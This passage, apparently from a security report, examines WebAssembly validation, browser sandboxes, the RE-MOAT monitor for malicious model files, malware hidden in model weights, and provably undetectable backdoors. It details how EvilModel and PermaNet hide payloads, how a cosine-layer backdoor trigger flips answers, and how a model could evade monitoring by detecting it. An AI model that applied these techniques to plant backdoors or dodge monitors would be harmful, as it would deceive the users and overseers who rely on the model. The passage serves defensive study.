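The example has no loops or branches. These make native code hard to check, because a jump can lead almost anywhere, even into the middle of an instruction. The checker would have to work out every route to each point in the program and the program's state after each one.

Wasm allows only blocks, loops and conditionals that nest inside one another, and a branch can lead only to a block or loop that encloses it. The validator tracks these on a second stack, the control stack. When a block opens, the validator records the types the block takes at its start, the types it must leave at its end, and the current height of the type stack. A branch to an ordinary block continues at the block's end, while a branch to a loop continues at the loop's start. The control stack already holds the types required at either point, so the validator can check them against the type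 stack as soon as it reaches the branch.

The digit-scoring layer from earlier sections multiplies and adds 784 times for each digit. In outline, the loop might look like this:

```
loop
    multiply, add, and move on to the next weight
    push 1 if any weights remain, otherwise 0
    br_if 0
end
```

The last instruction, `br_if 0`, pops a number and jumps back to the start of the loop unless the number is zero. The validator pops an `i32`, confirms that the stack holds the values that the start of the loop needs (here, none), and continues to `end`, where the stack must be back at the height it had when the loop opened. The validator reads the loop only once, even though the program runs it 784 times. If each iteration left an extra number on the stack, the validator would find the stack one too high at `end` and reject the module.

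Code after an unconditional branch can never run, so what the stack would contain there cannot be determined. The validator gives missing values a placeholder type that matches anything, but it still checks the rest. A third stack records which variables already have a value and is needed only for some newer types.

The validator never has to go back during this procedure. WebAssembly's *Type Soundness* gives the formal reason, which is that once the input types of a sequence of instructions are fixed, the validator can determine the output types from left to right without making guesses it would have to revise later.

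### What a valid module guarantees

The soundness theorem rules out behavior that the validation rules did not foresee. A valid module runs forever, finishes with a result of the declared type, throws an exception, or traps, stopping at once and giving the host an error. It reads and writes only its own variables and tables and its linear memory, a long array of bytes that the module uses for everything else. The record of which function called which is kept outside that array, so an overflow can't overwrite a return address, a method attackers have used against native programs for decades.

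The proof has two parts, preservation and progress. Preservation means that each step of a valid program leads to another valid state. Progress means that a valid program that has not finished always has a next step. Together they imply that a valid program never reaches a state the rules don't cover, as long as the functions supplied by the host also follow the rules.

This proof also exists in a form that software can check. According to Rossberg's *SpecTec has been adopted* (2025), researchers had machine-checked soundness before the first version of the standard came out. That proof, in Conrad Watt's *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, exposed several faults in the official text, which the designers corrected. Watt also wrote a type checker and proved that it follows the rules. Wasm, a far more complicated format than safetensors, therefore already has the kind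 of proven checker that d3banjan's blog post proposed for safetensors.

Keeping the proofs up to date is hard work. By March 2025, a project called WasmCert had covered most of version 2.0. *Designing and Maintaining an Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation*, a thesis about one half of that project, reports several more errors found in the specification during the work. Researchers at Imperial College London have since proved soundness for versions 1.0 and 2.0 from definitions generated by a tool called SpecTec. Legoupil, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) did the same for a proposed extension that lets a program switch between stacks. There seems to be no proof yet for all of version 3.0, which was released in September 2025.

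SpecTec is relevant to other formats too. The designers write the rules once, and the tool generates the mathematical definitions, the English text and the input for the proofs. Support for generating test files is in development. While building the tool, the designers found numerous bugs in the English text they had written by hand. Trail of Bits had given the safetensors developers similar advice, on a much smaller scale.

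All these proofs are about the specification. A browser's Wasm engine is a separate, much larger program that can have its own flaws.

### What validation leaves open

A valid module can run forever. For example, a loop whose only instruction is a branch to its own start passes every check. The embedder has to set a time limit, because no checker can decide for every program whether it will finish.

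It can also give wrong answers. If the last instruction of the example were `f32.sub`, the types would be the same and the function would return a × b − c. To rule this out, somebody has to state the right answer and prove that the module produces it. *A Program Logic for First-Order Encapsulated WebAssembly* (2018) provides rules for such proofs and applies them to a small library for storing sorted data. For inference code, the statement could be the model's computation graph, but each program would take a lot of work to prove, and the proof would show only that the program calculates what the graph describes.

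Wasm does prevent out-of-range accesses, but only at run time, because a program calculates most addresses as it runs and the validator can't check them in advance. The embedder makes sure that any access beyond the end of linear memory traps, so the user gets a crash instead of an intrusion.

Data inside linear memory has much less protection. Wasm treats linear memory as one array, so a C program that writes past the end of a list overwrites whatever comes next without causing a trap. *WADE* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting such attacks, notes that Wasm also lacks some defences that native programs have. All of linear memory is permanently writable, data sits at predictable addresses, and there are no stack canaries, the marker values that reveal an overflow. In this respect, a C program can be easier to attack when compiled to Wasm than when compiled to native code.

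If the January 2024 version of llama.cpp, with the flaws that Archibald found, were compiled to Wasm, a malicious GGUF file could still make the loader write past the end of its buffer. The overflow might corrupt the model or let the attacker take over the calculation. But the attacker would control only the module, not the user's account, and could do only what the module's imports allow.

### Imports as a list of permissions

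A Wasm module has no built-in way to open a file, use the network or read the clock. It can only call functions that the host provides, and it has to list every one of them in its import section, with a name and a type. Outside browsers, many hosts offer a standard set called WASI (the WebAssembly System Interface). A module that imports these two functions from it can read from files the host has opened and send data over a network connection:

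```
wasi_snapshot_preview1   fd_read
wasi_snapshot_preview1   sock_send
```

An image classifier has no obvious need for the second. It doesn't strictly need the first either, since the host can place the image and the weights in the module's memory and read the answer from there. Such a module could have an empty import list, and the worst it could then do to the computer is use up time and memory.

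Pickle files also name functions, but `getattr` can give a file access to more than those names show. Wasm has no instruction for looking up a host function by name, and a module can't use a function the host doesn't provide. The import list comes near the start of the file, so a host can refuse a module before most of it has downloaded. Even the start function, which runs automatically, has no access beyond the imports.

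*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) shows how a host can use a module's list of imports. The system lets organisations that don't trust each other combine their data and code. It quarantines each submitted module, compares its imports with permissions the organisations agreed on beforehand, and discards the module if they don't match.

How much the import list reveals about a module depends on the functions on it. If a host offers a function that runs any command, a module that imports only that function can do anything. In browsers, the module's author usually also writes the JavaScript that provides the functions, and validating the module doesn't cover that JavaScript. The 2cVM paper acknowledges that an approved module could encode private data in its approved output, which no check of the imports would reveal.

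### Where the weights go

Inference code is useless without weights, and a developer can put these inside the module or in a separate file.

In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) put the weights inside the Wasm module. They wanted to run models in a protected area of a small computer's processor, so that even someone with full control of the operating system could not copy the weights. A tool called onnx2c turned each ONNX model into C code, which an ordinary compiler turned into a Wasm module. For MobileNetV2, an image classifier, the ONNX file was 13.59 MiB and the C code was 14.2 MiB, presumably nearly all weights. The resulting single file contains the whole calculation, so the recipient needs no other AI software. But onnx2c supports only about half of ONNX's operations.

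This arrangement also loses the checks that safetensors makes. In a module, the weights are bytes without names, shapes or element types, so the validator can't check that a table has 784 rows, and a scanner can't list the tensors. The data segments together are also limited to about 4 GB, because their section stores its length as a 32-bit number. The 16 GB of Qwen3-8B would not fit.

If the weights are in a separate file, one module can serve many models, and the file can use the safetensors format with all its checks. The host needs a careful loader if it reads the file itself, whereas a mistake in a module's loader damages only the module's own memory, so loading in the module seems better for a complicated format like GGUF. Either way, the program copies the weights into linear memory, because standard Wasm has no instruction for mapping a file there. Two programs that use the same model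 would then each need their own copy, and would lose the benefit of sharing that Si and colleagues measured.

### Memory before and after Wasm 3.0

Until recently, most language models were too large for Wasm because it used 32-bit addresses, which limit a memory to 4 GB, or about two billion weights at two bytes each. Version 3.0 added 64-bit addresses. According to the release announcement (Rossberg, 2025), the theoretical limit is now 16 exabytes, but browsers allow only 16 GB. Qwen3-8B at full size would leave almost no working space in a browser, though a version quantized to four bits per weight would fit easily. Outside browsers, the limit is the computer's own memory.

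Larger memories are slower to use. *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025), from the team behind Firefox's SpiderMonkey engine, describes how browsers make 32-bit memory fast. The browser reserves 4 GB of addresses for every module, however little memory the module needs, and makes the unused part inaccessible. No 32-bit address can point outside the reserved range, so the processor catches every bad access and the program needs no checks. The browser cannot reserve the whole 64-bit range, so the engine has to compare each address with the memory's size before using it.

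Version 3.0 also lets one module have several memories. Each instruction specifies which memory it uses, so a developer could keep the weights in one and everything else in another. An overflow in the working data then could not reach the weights, although instructions that use the weights' memory could still overwrite them.

### Graphics processors and WASI-NN

Large models usually run on graphics processors, but Wasm has no instructions for them. A module has to use a graphics processor through its host, which does its part of the work in native code.

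In browsers, a web page can use the WebNN interface to describe a model as a graph of standard operations. *WebNN is the future of browsers AI* (2025) explains that the browser checks the graph, converts it and passes it to an operating system library, such as DirectML on Windows or Core ML on Apple's systems. The page's author supplies only the graph, which has the same advantages and limits as an ONNX file without custom operations.

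In WASI-NN, the equivalent for other hosts, the module instead gives the host a complete model and the name of its file format, then sends inputs and receives outputs. An example in the Bytecode Alliance's *Machine Learning in WebAssembly* loads the image classifier AlexNet as two files, a graph and its weights, in the format of Intel's OpenVINO library. The interface deliberately does not define individual operations. Its documentation, *wasi-nn*, argues that these change too quickly to standardise, and compares the approach to the way browsers handle image formats.

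That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because image decoders have a long record of memory errors. With WASI-NN, validation covers the code around the model, but a native program reads the model file and does the calculation. If the file exploits a flaw in that program, the module's sandbox won't contain the attack. All the weaknesses of the model formats described in earlier sections therefore still apply.

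Vandenberghe and colleagues also criticise WASI-NN because its designers modelled it on an early version of WebNN and have not kept up with later ones. They argue that if WASI-NN offered WebNN's operations, models could run at nearly native speed. This would also be safer, since the host would receive a graph it can check operation by operation rather than a file in someone else's format.

In *TinyContainer* (2026), a system for very small devices, the device's owner installs the machine-learning code in advance, and modules call it. This is efficient even on a slow chip, but each device can run only the types of model that its owner has planned for.

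| Arrangement | What does the calculation | What Wasm validation covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model compiled into the module | the module | all the inference code, but not the shapes of the weights |
| Inference program as a module, weights in a separate file | the module | all the inference code, while the weights need their own check |
| WebNN | the browser and the operating system | only the code around the model, while the browser checks the graph |
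| WASI-NN | a native program on the host | only the code around the model |
| Code installed in advance | the host | only the code around the model |

### Speed compared with native code

Only the first two arrangements put the whole calculation under Wasm's rules, so their speed decides how practical that is. The measurements vary widely.

| Test | Native | Wasm | Wasm time ÷ native time |
|---|---|---|---|
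| Multiplying a 512 × 512 table by a list | – | – | 1.05 |
| Digit recognition, 5,000 runs | 2.404 s | 2.696 s | 1.12 |
| The same, with relaxed arithmetic in the native program | 1.281 s | 2.696 s | 2.10 |
| MobileNetV2, one image | 201.18 | 386.72 | 1.92 |
| Sorting 100 numbers on a microcontroller | 577.5 µs | 6,358 µs | 11.0 |

The first three rows come from the 2cVM paper, which used Wasmtime on an AMD server. The fourth comes from Vandenberghe and colleagues, who used the main processor of an Nvidia Jetson board. In their test, Wasm took nearly twice as long as native code. The 6 percent added delay in their abstract compares Wasm inside the protected area with Wasm outside it. Their paper gives the Wasm and native times in microseconds, which doesn't affect the ratio but is probably a mistake for milliseconds, because MobileNetV2 needs about 300 million multiplications per image.

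The last row, from *WebAssembly on Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2025), shows the slowdown when the host interprets instructions one at a time instead of translating them first. The paper calls the result encouraging, but an elevenfold slowdown would be hard to accept for inference.

Relaxed arithmetic explains the jump between the second and third rows. It lets a compiler reorder additions, which speeds up the code but can change the last digits of a result. The 2cVM paper treats this as impossible in Wasm, whose rules fix the result of each instruction. That claim seems too strong, because a compiler could reorder the additions before it produces the module. Wasm 3.0 also has relaxed vector instructions, whose results may differ slightly between processors, and a deterministic profile for users who need identical results everywhere. Part of the gap may therefore be avoidable.

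Wasm's speed also depends on the pattern of memory access. In the 2cVM tests, Wasm read memory in sequence as fast as native code, but jumping around in a large memory took about 13 times as long, and random database lookups ran at half the native speed. These results are fairly favorable for neural networks, which mostly read their weights in order.

None of these tests involved a large language model or compared Wasm with code running on a graphics processor, where the difference would be far larger. A slowdown of up to about two times seems acceptable for small models on an ordinary processor, in exchange for inference code that a recipient can check. For large models, the lack of access to graphics hardware matters more than any result in the table.

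### Validated weights together with validated code

No format in general use seems to combine validated code with validated weights. A WebAssembly module that contains the weights has validated code, but the weights are unlabelled. A safetensors repository has validated weights but often needs Python. WASI-NN relies on a native program to handle the model file.

The nearest candidate, a portable file format for WebNN, replaces the code with a graph. A W3C working group discussed it in March 2026. According to W3C's *WebML WG Teleconference* (2026), the proposal has a readable text version of the graph, a JSON version for software, and an optional container for the weights. One participant had first suggested GGUF for the weights but now thought safetensors might suit better. Nobody objected to the idea, and the chair invited further review. A software package for the proposal, *webnn-graph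 0.3.0*, already uses a manifest that lists each tensor's shape, type, offset and size, so a program can check the weights against the graph. The format could describe only models that WebNN's operations cover.

For other models, a developer could already publish a Wasm module with no imports next to a safetensors file, and the host could validate both and copy the tensors into the module's memory. The only missing part is a standard list, readable before anything runs, of the tensors that the module expects and their shapes. A custom section in the module could hold that list. The host would then compare it with the safetensors header and reject a mismatched pair before downloading any weights.

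## How a file format differs from a browser sandbox

Validating a WebAssembly module and its weights shows that both files obey their rules, but it does not control which files, servers or devices the running model can reach. A sandbox limits that access, whatever the code tries to do. W3C's WebAssembly specification leaves these limits to the host program. A module can access the computer only through functions the host offers, and choosing those functions is "an embedder's responsibility".

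### A model in a browser tab

Suppose a web page summarises documents with a small language model that runs on the visitor's computer. The page downloads a Wasm module with the inference code and a safetensors file with the weights. Its JavaScript copies the visitor's document into the module's memory and displays the summary. Five layers limit the damage if the module is malicious.

| Layer | What it prevents | What enforces it |
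|---|---|---|
| Validation | badly typed instructions and calls to functions the module has not listed | the Wasm engine, before the module runs |
| Memory bounds | access to anything outside the module's own memory | the Wasm engine, at every access |
| Separate processes | access to other sites' pages and data | the browser |
| Operating-system limits | opening files or starting programs | the operating system, as the browser has instructed it |
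| Rules on contacting sites | sending data to servers that the site's owner has not approved | the browser, if the site's owner has supplied a list |

The third and fourth layers matter if a flaw in the engine lets the module escape from its own memory. The attacker's code then controls a renderer, the process in which the browser displays the page and runs its code. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes how Chrome, which Google builds on the open-source Chromium project, limits the damage. On desktop computers, each renderer handles pages from only one site. A more privileged browser process checks the renderers' requests and refuses those for another site's data. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* warns that an attacker who controls a renderer can forge messages to the rest of the browser, so the browser process can't rely on a renderer's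 description of itself.

The operating system adds its own limits. Chromium's *Sandbox*, which covers the Windows version, tells developers to assume that sandboxed code is malicious almost from the moment it starts. A renderer has so few rights that Windows denies it access to nearly every existing file, and it can't use the clipboard or start another program. When it legitimately needs a resource, the browser process opens the resource and passes it to the renderer. This is practical because renderers don't need direct access to the disk, the network or devices, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes two mechanisms that Chrome uses on Linux, one that blocks access to most resources and another that restricts which requests a process can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

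The last layer depends on the site. By default, a page can send data to almost any server, although it usually can't read the reply unless that server allows it. A site's owner can restrict this with a Content Security Policy, a list of the servers the page may contact. The policy helps when an honest site uses a stranger's model, but not when the site itself is dishonest, because the site's owner writes the list.

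### Four points of difference

| | File format | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| What it constrains | the contents of the file | the surroundings of the running code |
| When it acts | before anything uses the file | while the code runs |
| Who enforces it | the loader or a separate checker | the host program and the operating system |
| Whether it travels with the file | yes, because anyone can repeat the check on the same bytes | no, because each machine has its own |

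Wasm's memory bounds belong partly in each column, because the specification requires them but the engine enforces them while the module runs.

The difference in the last row matters most in practice. A safetensors file that contains only tensors still contains only tensors after someone copies it to another computer, although a badly written loader there may skip the checks. A sandbox isn't copied along with the code it restricts, so the same Wasm module might have no access to files in a browser but full access to a folder in a standalone program if the user has granted it.

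Even Chrome's protection varies between devices. Desktop versions isolate every site. On Android phones with at least about 2 GB of memory, Chrome isolates only some sites, such as those where the user has entered a password. On Android phones with less memory and on iPhones, it has no site isolation. A visitor who opens the summariser on a laptop and then on a phone therefore runs the same files with different protection.

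A llamafile's built-in sandbox does travel with the file, but it gives no protection against a malicious author.

### The four combinations

A file may be checked or unchecked, and the program that uses it may be confined or unconfined.

| | Confined | Unconfined |
|---|---|---|
| **Checked** | a validated Wasm module with safetensors weights in a browser tab | a safetensors file in an ordinary program on a laptop |
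| **Unchecked** | a pickle checkpoint in a virtual machine without network access | a stranger's Python code, run with `trust_remote_code` on a laptop |

An ordinary program can load a safetensors file safely as long as the loader works correctly. If the loader has a memory error like those in the GGUF loaders, an attacker may gain all the user's permissions, because there is no second barrier. If a pickle is loaded inside a virtual machine, the attacker's code can run freely, but it finds no passwords there and cannot send data out. If an ordinary program loads a pickle, the user's safety depends entirely on the file's author.

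If a model exists only as a pickle, a user can load it once in a virtual machine, save the weights as safetensors, and use the new file elsewhere. The pickle's code stays in the virtual machine, though it could alter the weights before they are saved. The virtual machine should contain nothing valuable, since HiddenLayer was able to hijack Hugging Face's conversion service through pickles that the service loaded.

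### How browser sandboxes fail

*Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google had fixed eight Chrome zero-days in 2026 by November 10. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the developer has had time to fix it. Google fixed the same number in all of 2025, according to *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (International Business Times, 2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days for 2025 across all the products it follows.

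Many of these flaws don't break the whole sandbox. One was in V8, Chrome's engine for JavaScript and WebAssembly, and let a malicious page run code inside the sandbox (Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)*). The eighth flaw of 2026, in a library for processing XML documents, had a similar effect. Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code* explains that an attacker would generally need a second flaw to escape from the sandbox or install malware. Without one, the attacker could still read or change data in the affected process, which in the summariser's case includes the visitor's document.

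An attacker could look for a second flaw in the graphics software. When a model uses the graphics processor, Chrome passes its commands to a separate GPU process, which Chromium's documentation describes as less tightly restricted than the renderers. In April 2026, Google fixed a flaw in Dawn, the part of Chrome that gives pages access to the graphics processor through the WebGPU interface. Attackers already had a working exploit. According to Help Net Security's *Google fixes Chrome zero-day with in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-5281)* (2026), the flaw was useful to someone who had already taken over a renderer.

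Some graphics flaws might need no first step. Averlon's *CVE-2026-6296* describes one in ANGLE, which translates a page's graphics commands for the computer's own graphics software. A malicious page might be able to use it to escape the sandbox, and the entry rates it 9.6 out of 10. In late 2025, attackers exploited a different ANGLE flaw, in which the library miscalculated the size of a buffer (ITdaily's *Google fixes eighth Chrome zero-day of 2025* (2025)).

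Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), from July, covers 370 security fixes, including seven for critical flaws and 71 for high-severity ones. Of those 78 flaws, 21 were in ANGLE, Chrome's graphics layer, and only three were in V8, its JavaScript engine. Google's own staff reported all 21, so the difference may partly reflect where they were searching. Still, a model that runs only on the main processor avoids a part of the browser with many serious flaws, though it runs much more slowly.

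Chrome 147 also fixed two critical flaws in WebML, Chrome's component for running models, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome 147 Patches 60 Vulnerabilities, Including Two Critical Flaws Worth $86,000*. One was a buffer overflow and the other an integer overflow. Researchers found the same kinds of mistake in GGUF loaders. A browser that runs the model for the page has to handle untrusted data in native code, just as a desktop program does.

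An attacker can use more or fewer of these flaws depending on what they supply. A malicious page can call any part of the browser that pages have access to. A Wasm module with no imports can't call the XML or graphics code, so an attacker who supplies only that module has to find a flaw in the Wasm engine or in how the page handles the module's output. A short import list therefore makes the sandbox harder to attack, even though the list is part of the file.

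The number of fixes is a poor measure of how unsafe a browser is. Google's update of December 1, 2026 fixed 229 flaws, 21 of them critical, but Google reported no attacks using them. PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (2026) suggests that lists this long may reflect researchers using AI to find more flaws. How long users wait for a fix matters more. Clubic's *Google corrige une rare faille critique dans Chrome* describes a flaw that could let a page run code outside the sandbox. Google's staff found it in late August and released the fix on November 23, and the automatic update could take weeks more to reach everyone.

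Removing features can also help. The XML flaw was in a library written in 1999, and on November 17 Google withdrew support for the feature that used it. Browser developers can rarely remove features, because existing sites may need them.

### Leaks through the hardware

W3C also warns that Wasm code may be open to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. The best-known example, Spectre, exploits the way a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, the cache. By timing later reads, a program may be able to work out data it was never allowed to read. Wasm's memory bounds can fail to stop this, because the forbidden read happens only while the processor is running wrongly predicted instructions.

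Chrome's main defence is to keep other sites' data out of the process. It also restricts features that allow very precise timing, including memory shared between threads. A page can use shared memory only in a special mode, where all content from other sites must be set to allow loading in the same process. This affects AI models because a Wasm program needs shared memory to split its calculation across several processor cores.

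Published figures don't show how often attackers use such leaks. Google's July list has at least seven entries for side channels, including one in the GPU code, but it isn't clear from the list which involve the hardware.

### What a sandbox allows by design

The summariser's page can send the visitor's document to its own server even if both files are valid, the module has no imports, and the browser enforces every rule correctly. The page's JavaScript already has the document, and the site's policy will normally allow connections to the site's own server. A visitor who chose a local model for privacy would see no difference on the screen.

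If the model still works after the user disconnects from the internet, it is running locally. This doesn't prove that the document stays private, since the page could store the text and send it during a later visit.

The sandbox also allows heavy use of the computer. On Windows, Chrome's sandbox could limit a renderer's processor time and memory but currently doesn't. *WebAssembly and Security* (Perrone and Romano, 2024) lists cryptocurrency mining among the known abuses of Wasm, and a miner needs little more than processor time and a connection to its owner's server.

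The sandbox also does not check the model's answers. The malicious templates from November 2026 produced instructions for users to paste a command into a Windows command window. The same instructions would work from a browser tab, because the user would copy the command out of the sandbox.

### Watching a model outside a browser

Most people who download a model run it in an ordinary Python program, without any of these layers. In June 2026, Digregorio and colleagues proposed MOAT, a way to detect attacks in that setting, and built a Linux version, RE-MOAT. It monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, use the network or start another program.

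Monitoring ordinary software this way causes many false alarms, because programs differ so much in what they legitimately do. Models differ less, since loading any PyTorch model mainly involves reading its file and reserving memory, whatever calculations the model does. The researchers could therefore write one list of expected actions for each combination of library and phase, such as loading in PyTorch or prediction in Keras.

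They ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from the Hub, then reviewed each new kind of action by hand. The five finished lists have 4 to 21 entries each. An entry can be specific enough to let a model read its own file but not the computer's password file.

To test an untrusted model, RE-MOAT works in this order:

1. It imports the libraries and prepares the hardware, so that these steps don't cause alarms.
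2. It sends a signal to start monitoring and calls the library's normal loading or prediction function.
3. It intercepts each system call, translates it into an action such as reading a particular file, and compares the action with the list.
4. It records any action that isn't on the list, and stops monitoring when the function finishes.

The tool detected all 31 attacks that the researchers tried. The attacks used TensorFlow operations, published flaws in Keras and PyTorch, and a Keras flaw that was not yet public. The researchers had noticed the unpublished flaw when they saw in the tool's records that a harmless model had loaded a second model file.

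They also scanned 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from the Hub. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. This compares very well with the false alarm rates of pickle scanners, but it gives little evidence about missed attacks, because nobody inspected the files that passed. The scan also covered only loading, so it would have missed an attack that runs only at the first prediction. Another 10,815 files were excluded because they needed extra libraries, and such files may be more likely than others to contain unusual code.

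The tool made no mistakes on 334 files from Kellas and colleagues' collection, judged by the researchers' own, newer labels. By the older labels, it missed 21 of 80 malicious files. Eighteen of those only print a message or do something similar, and the other three do no harm when loaded. The new labels are reasonable for a tool that looks for damage to the computer, but the 18 should count as malicious for a scanner that flags any unexpected code.

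Monitoring added fairly little time. On a laptop, preparation added between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds on average, and the monitoring itself added between 0.001 and 3.2 seconds. The time added to loading grows with file size, while monitoring adds little to prediction because arithmetic needs no system calls. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that an experienced analyst could add another library in one or two working days.

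That overhead is acceptable for a scanner that tests each model once. For constant monitoring, the researchers recommend a faster method, such as eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. They consider seccomp, the system-call filter that Chrome uses on Linux, a poor fit because it can't easily distinguish reading the model from reading a private file.

RE-MOAT records forbidden actions but doesn't block them, so a malicious model can do damage during the test unless a sandbox confines it. A clean result also proves less than passing a format check does. A malicious model could detect the monitoring and avoid forbidden actions until it reaches a user's computer, and RE-MOAT has no defence against this. The researchers know of no model on the Hub that does this, but attackers have had little reason to try while few people use such tools.

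### Containers and lightweight virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of the files and network but shares the kernel with the rest of the computer. A lightweight virtual machine has its own kernel, and it starts much faster than a full virtual machine because it simulates only a few devices.

| Environment | What malicious code has to break to escape | Files it can reach | Network access |
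|---|---|---|---|
| Browser tab | the browser's engine and process limits | those the user gives the page | on, subject to the site's policy |
| Container | the shared kernel or the container software | folders the user shares | usually on unless the user turns it off |
| Lightweight virtual machine | the software that runs the virtual machine | disks and folders the user attaches | depends on the settings |

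A single kernel flaw may give an attacker in a container control of the whole computer. In a virtual machine, the same flaw gives control of only the inner kernel, and the attacker still has to get through the software around it. A container is easier to set up and to use with a graphics processor, but in both cases access to the graphics driver exposes more code to attack.

Chromium's sandbox documentation warns that virtual machines don't provide security by themselves. If a virtual machine shares the user's home folder and has an open network connection, a malicious pickle can steal files without escaping it. For a model available only as a pickle, a virtual machine with no network and a single shared folder for the model is the safer choice, because any malicious code in the pickle will run when it is loaded, and only the environment can limit what that code does.

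## Valid files with hostile weights, and what signatures add

A safetensors loader checks that a tensor has the right number of bytes, but it accepts any values for those bytes. The table of weights in the digit-scoring layer occupies 31,360 bytes, and every combination of values passes the structural checks. Some combinations recognise digits well, some do so while also storing malware, and some give the wrong digit whenever a certain mark appears in the corner of the image. A sandbox doesn't help, because it doesn't change the weights.

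### Data hidden in the weights

Weights often have more precision than a model needs. Changing a weight from 0.01234567 to 0.01239999 barely affects the model's answers, so an attacker can store other data in the last digits, which are the low-order bits of each number in the file.

Wang, Liu and Cui (2021), in *EvilModel*, overwrote three of each weight's four bytes with malware. They set the remaining byte, which determines the weight's sign and approximate size, to one of two fixed values. Their main test used a 178 MB version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, which they had trained to recognise clothing. They put the malware in a layer of 4,096 neurons, each with room for 12 kB.

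| Neurons replaced | Malware stored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 93.75% |
| 1,025 | 12 MB | 93.63% |
| 2,050 | 24 MB | 93.11% |
| 2,285 | 26.8 MB | one percentage point lost |
| 3,150, then retrained | 36.9 MB | at most one percentage point lost |
| all 4,096 | 48 MB | about 10%, the same as guessing |

The 36.9 MB of malware made up a fifth of the file. Wang and colleagues uploaded some of their altered models to VirusTotal, a service that scanned them with 58 antivirus engines, and none flagged them. Small models could hold less malware. MobileNet, a 13.55 MB model, fell from 71.9 to 0.1 percent accuracy with 7.1 MB of malware inside.

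Counting the small weights in each neuron would have exposed these files, though. The fixed byte forced every replaced weight to a size between 0.0078 and 0.0313. In an ordinary neuron that the researchers examined, 97 of the 2,048 weights were smaller than 0.001, so a neuron with no weights that small is suspicious. Overwriting only the low-order bits is harder to detect this way because it barely changes the weights' sizes. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) tried that method on several models and found room for significant amounts of data in all of them.

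Wang and colleagues assumed that a program already on the victim's computer would extract and run the hidden malware. That program could instead download the malware from a website, so hiding it in the weights mainly makes its delivery less likely to be noticed.

### Erasing hidden data

A model that works just as well after someone overwrites its low-order bits doesn't need those bits. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) uses this to save space, by measuring how much data the weights could hide and then storing them with fewer bits. Storing fewer bits also destroys hidden data. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit number type, keeps only the first two bytes of a four-byte weight, so converting an EvilModel file to it would destroy two of every three bytes of malware. Fine-tuning also changes the weights and can break the malware.

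Rounding is an easy precaution, but it doesn't remove all hidden data. An attacker who publishes an already quantized model can use the bits that remain. *(A)iSpy* (2026) found that data spread across large groups of weights (1,024 per group) survives fine-tuning and pruning much better than data in low-order bits.

*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) describes PermaNet, which stores a message in the order of a model's weights. In many networks, the neurons of a layer can swap places without changing the result, as long as their connections move with them. A layer of 4,096 neurons can encode about 5.4 kB this way, in theory with no loss of accuracy. Rounding the weights would leave most of the order intact, but shuffling the neurons again would erase the message. The paper also tests a countermeasure that completely removed PermaNet's messages and made data hidden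 by earlier methods unreadable, with little effect on performance.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is harder to erase because it is part of the model's calculation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are also practically impossible to find. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by slightly changing a few digits in it.

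They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test does barely better than guessing at telling the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size (polynomial time). Each of their three constructions depends on an unproven assumption that some problem is hard.

| Construction | Models it works for | What the tester may examine | Assumption |
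|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | any classifier | only the model's answers | one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Altered random cosines | networks with one layer of random cosine functions | all the weights and training data | certain lattice problems are hard |
| Altered random ReLUs | networks with one layer of random ReLUs, a simpler function | all the weights and training data | it is hard to find a planted clique, a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network |

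The signature construction adds a small part to the model that treats the least significant digits of an input as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the added part changes the model's answer. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the attacker's secret key, so a tester will never find an input that triggers the backdoor. But someone who inspects the weights may recognise the added part, since the construction does not hide it.

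The cosine construction withstands inspection of the weights. The model's answer is the sign of a sum:

sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker picks numbers gᵢ that look random but share a secret pattern. For one secret input change k, the product gᵢ·k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input therefore moves every cosine by half a cycle:

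cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81
cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81

Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. The attacker can follow the agreed training method exactly, using the bank's own data, and tamper only with the random numbers. A test that detected the pattern in those numbers would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

### The assumptions after the results of 2026

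In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of short conditions. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

This is less than exponential but far more than polynomial. Refuting the hypothesis doesn't affect the backdoor theorem, which assumes only that the problems it is based on have no polynomial-time solutions.

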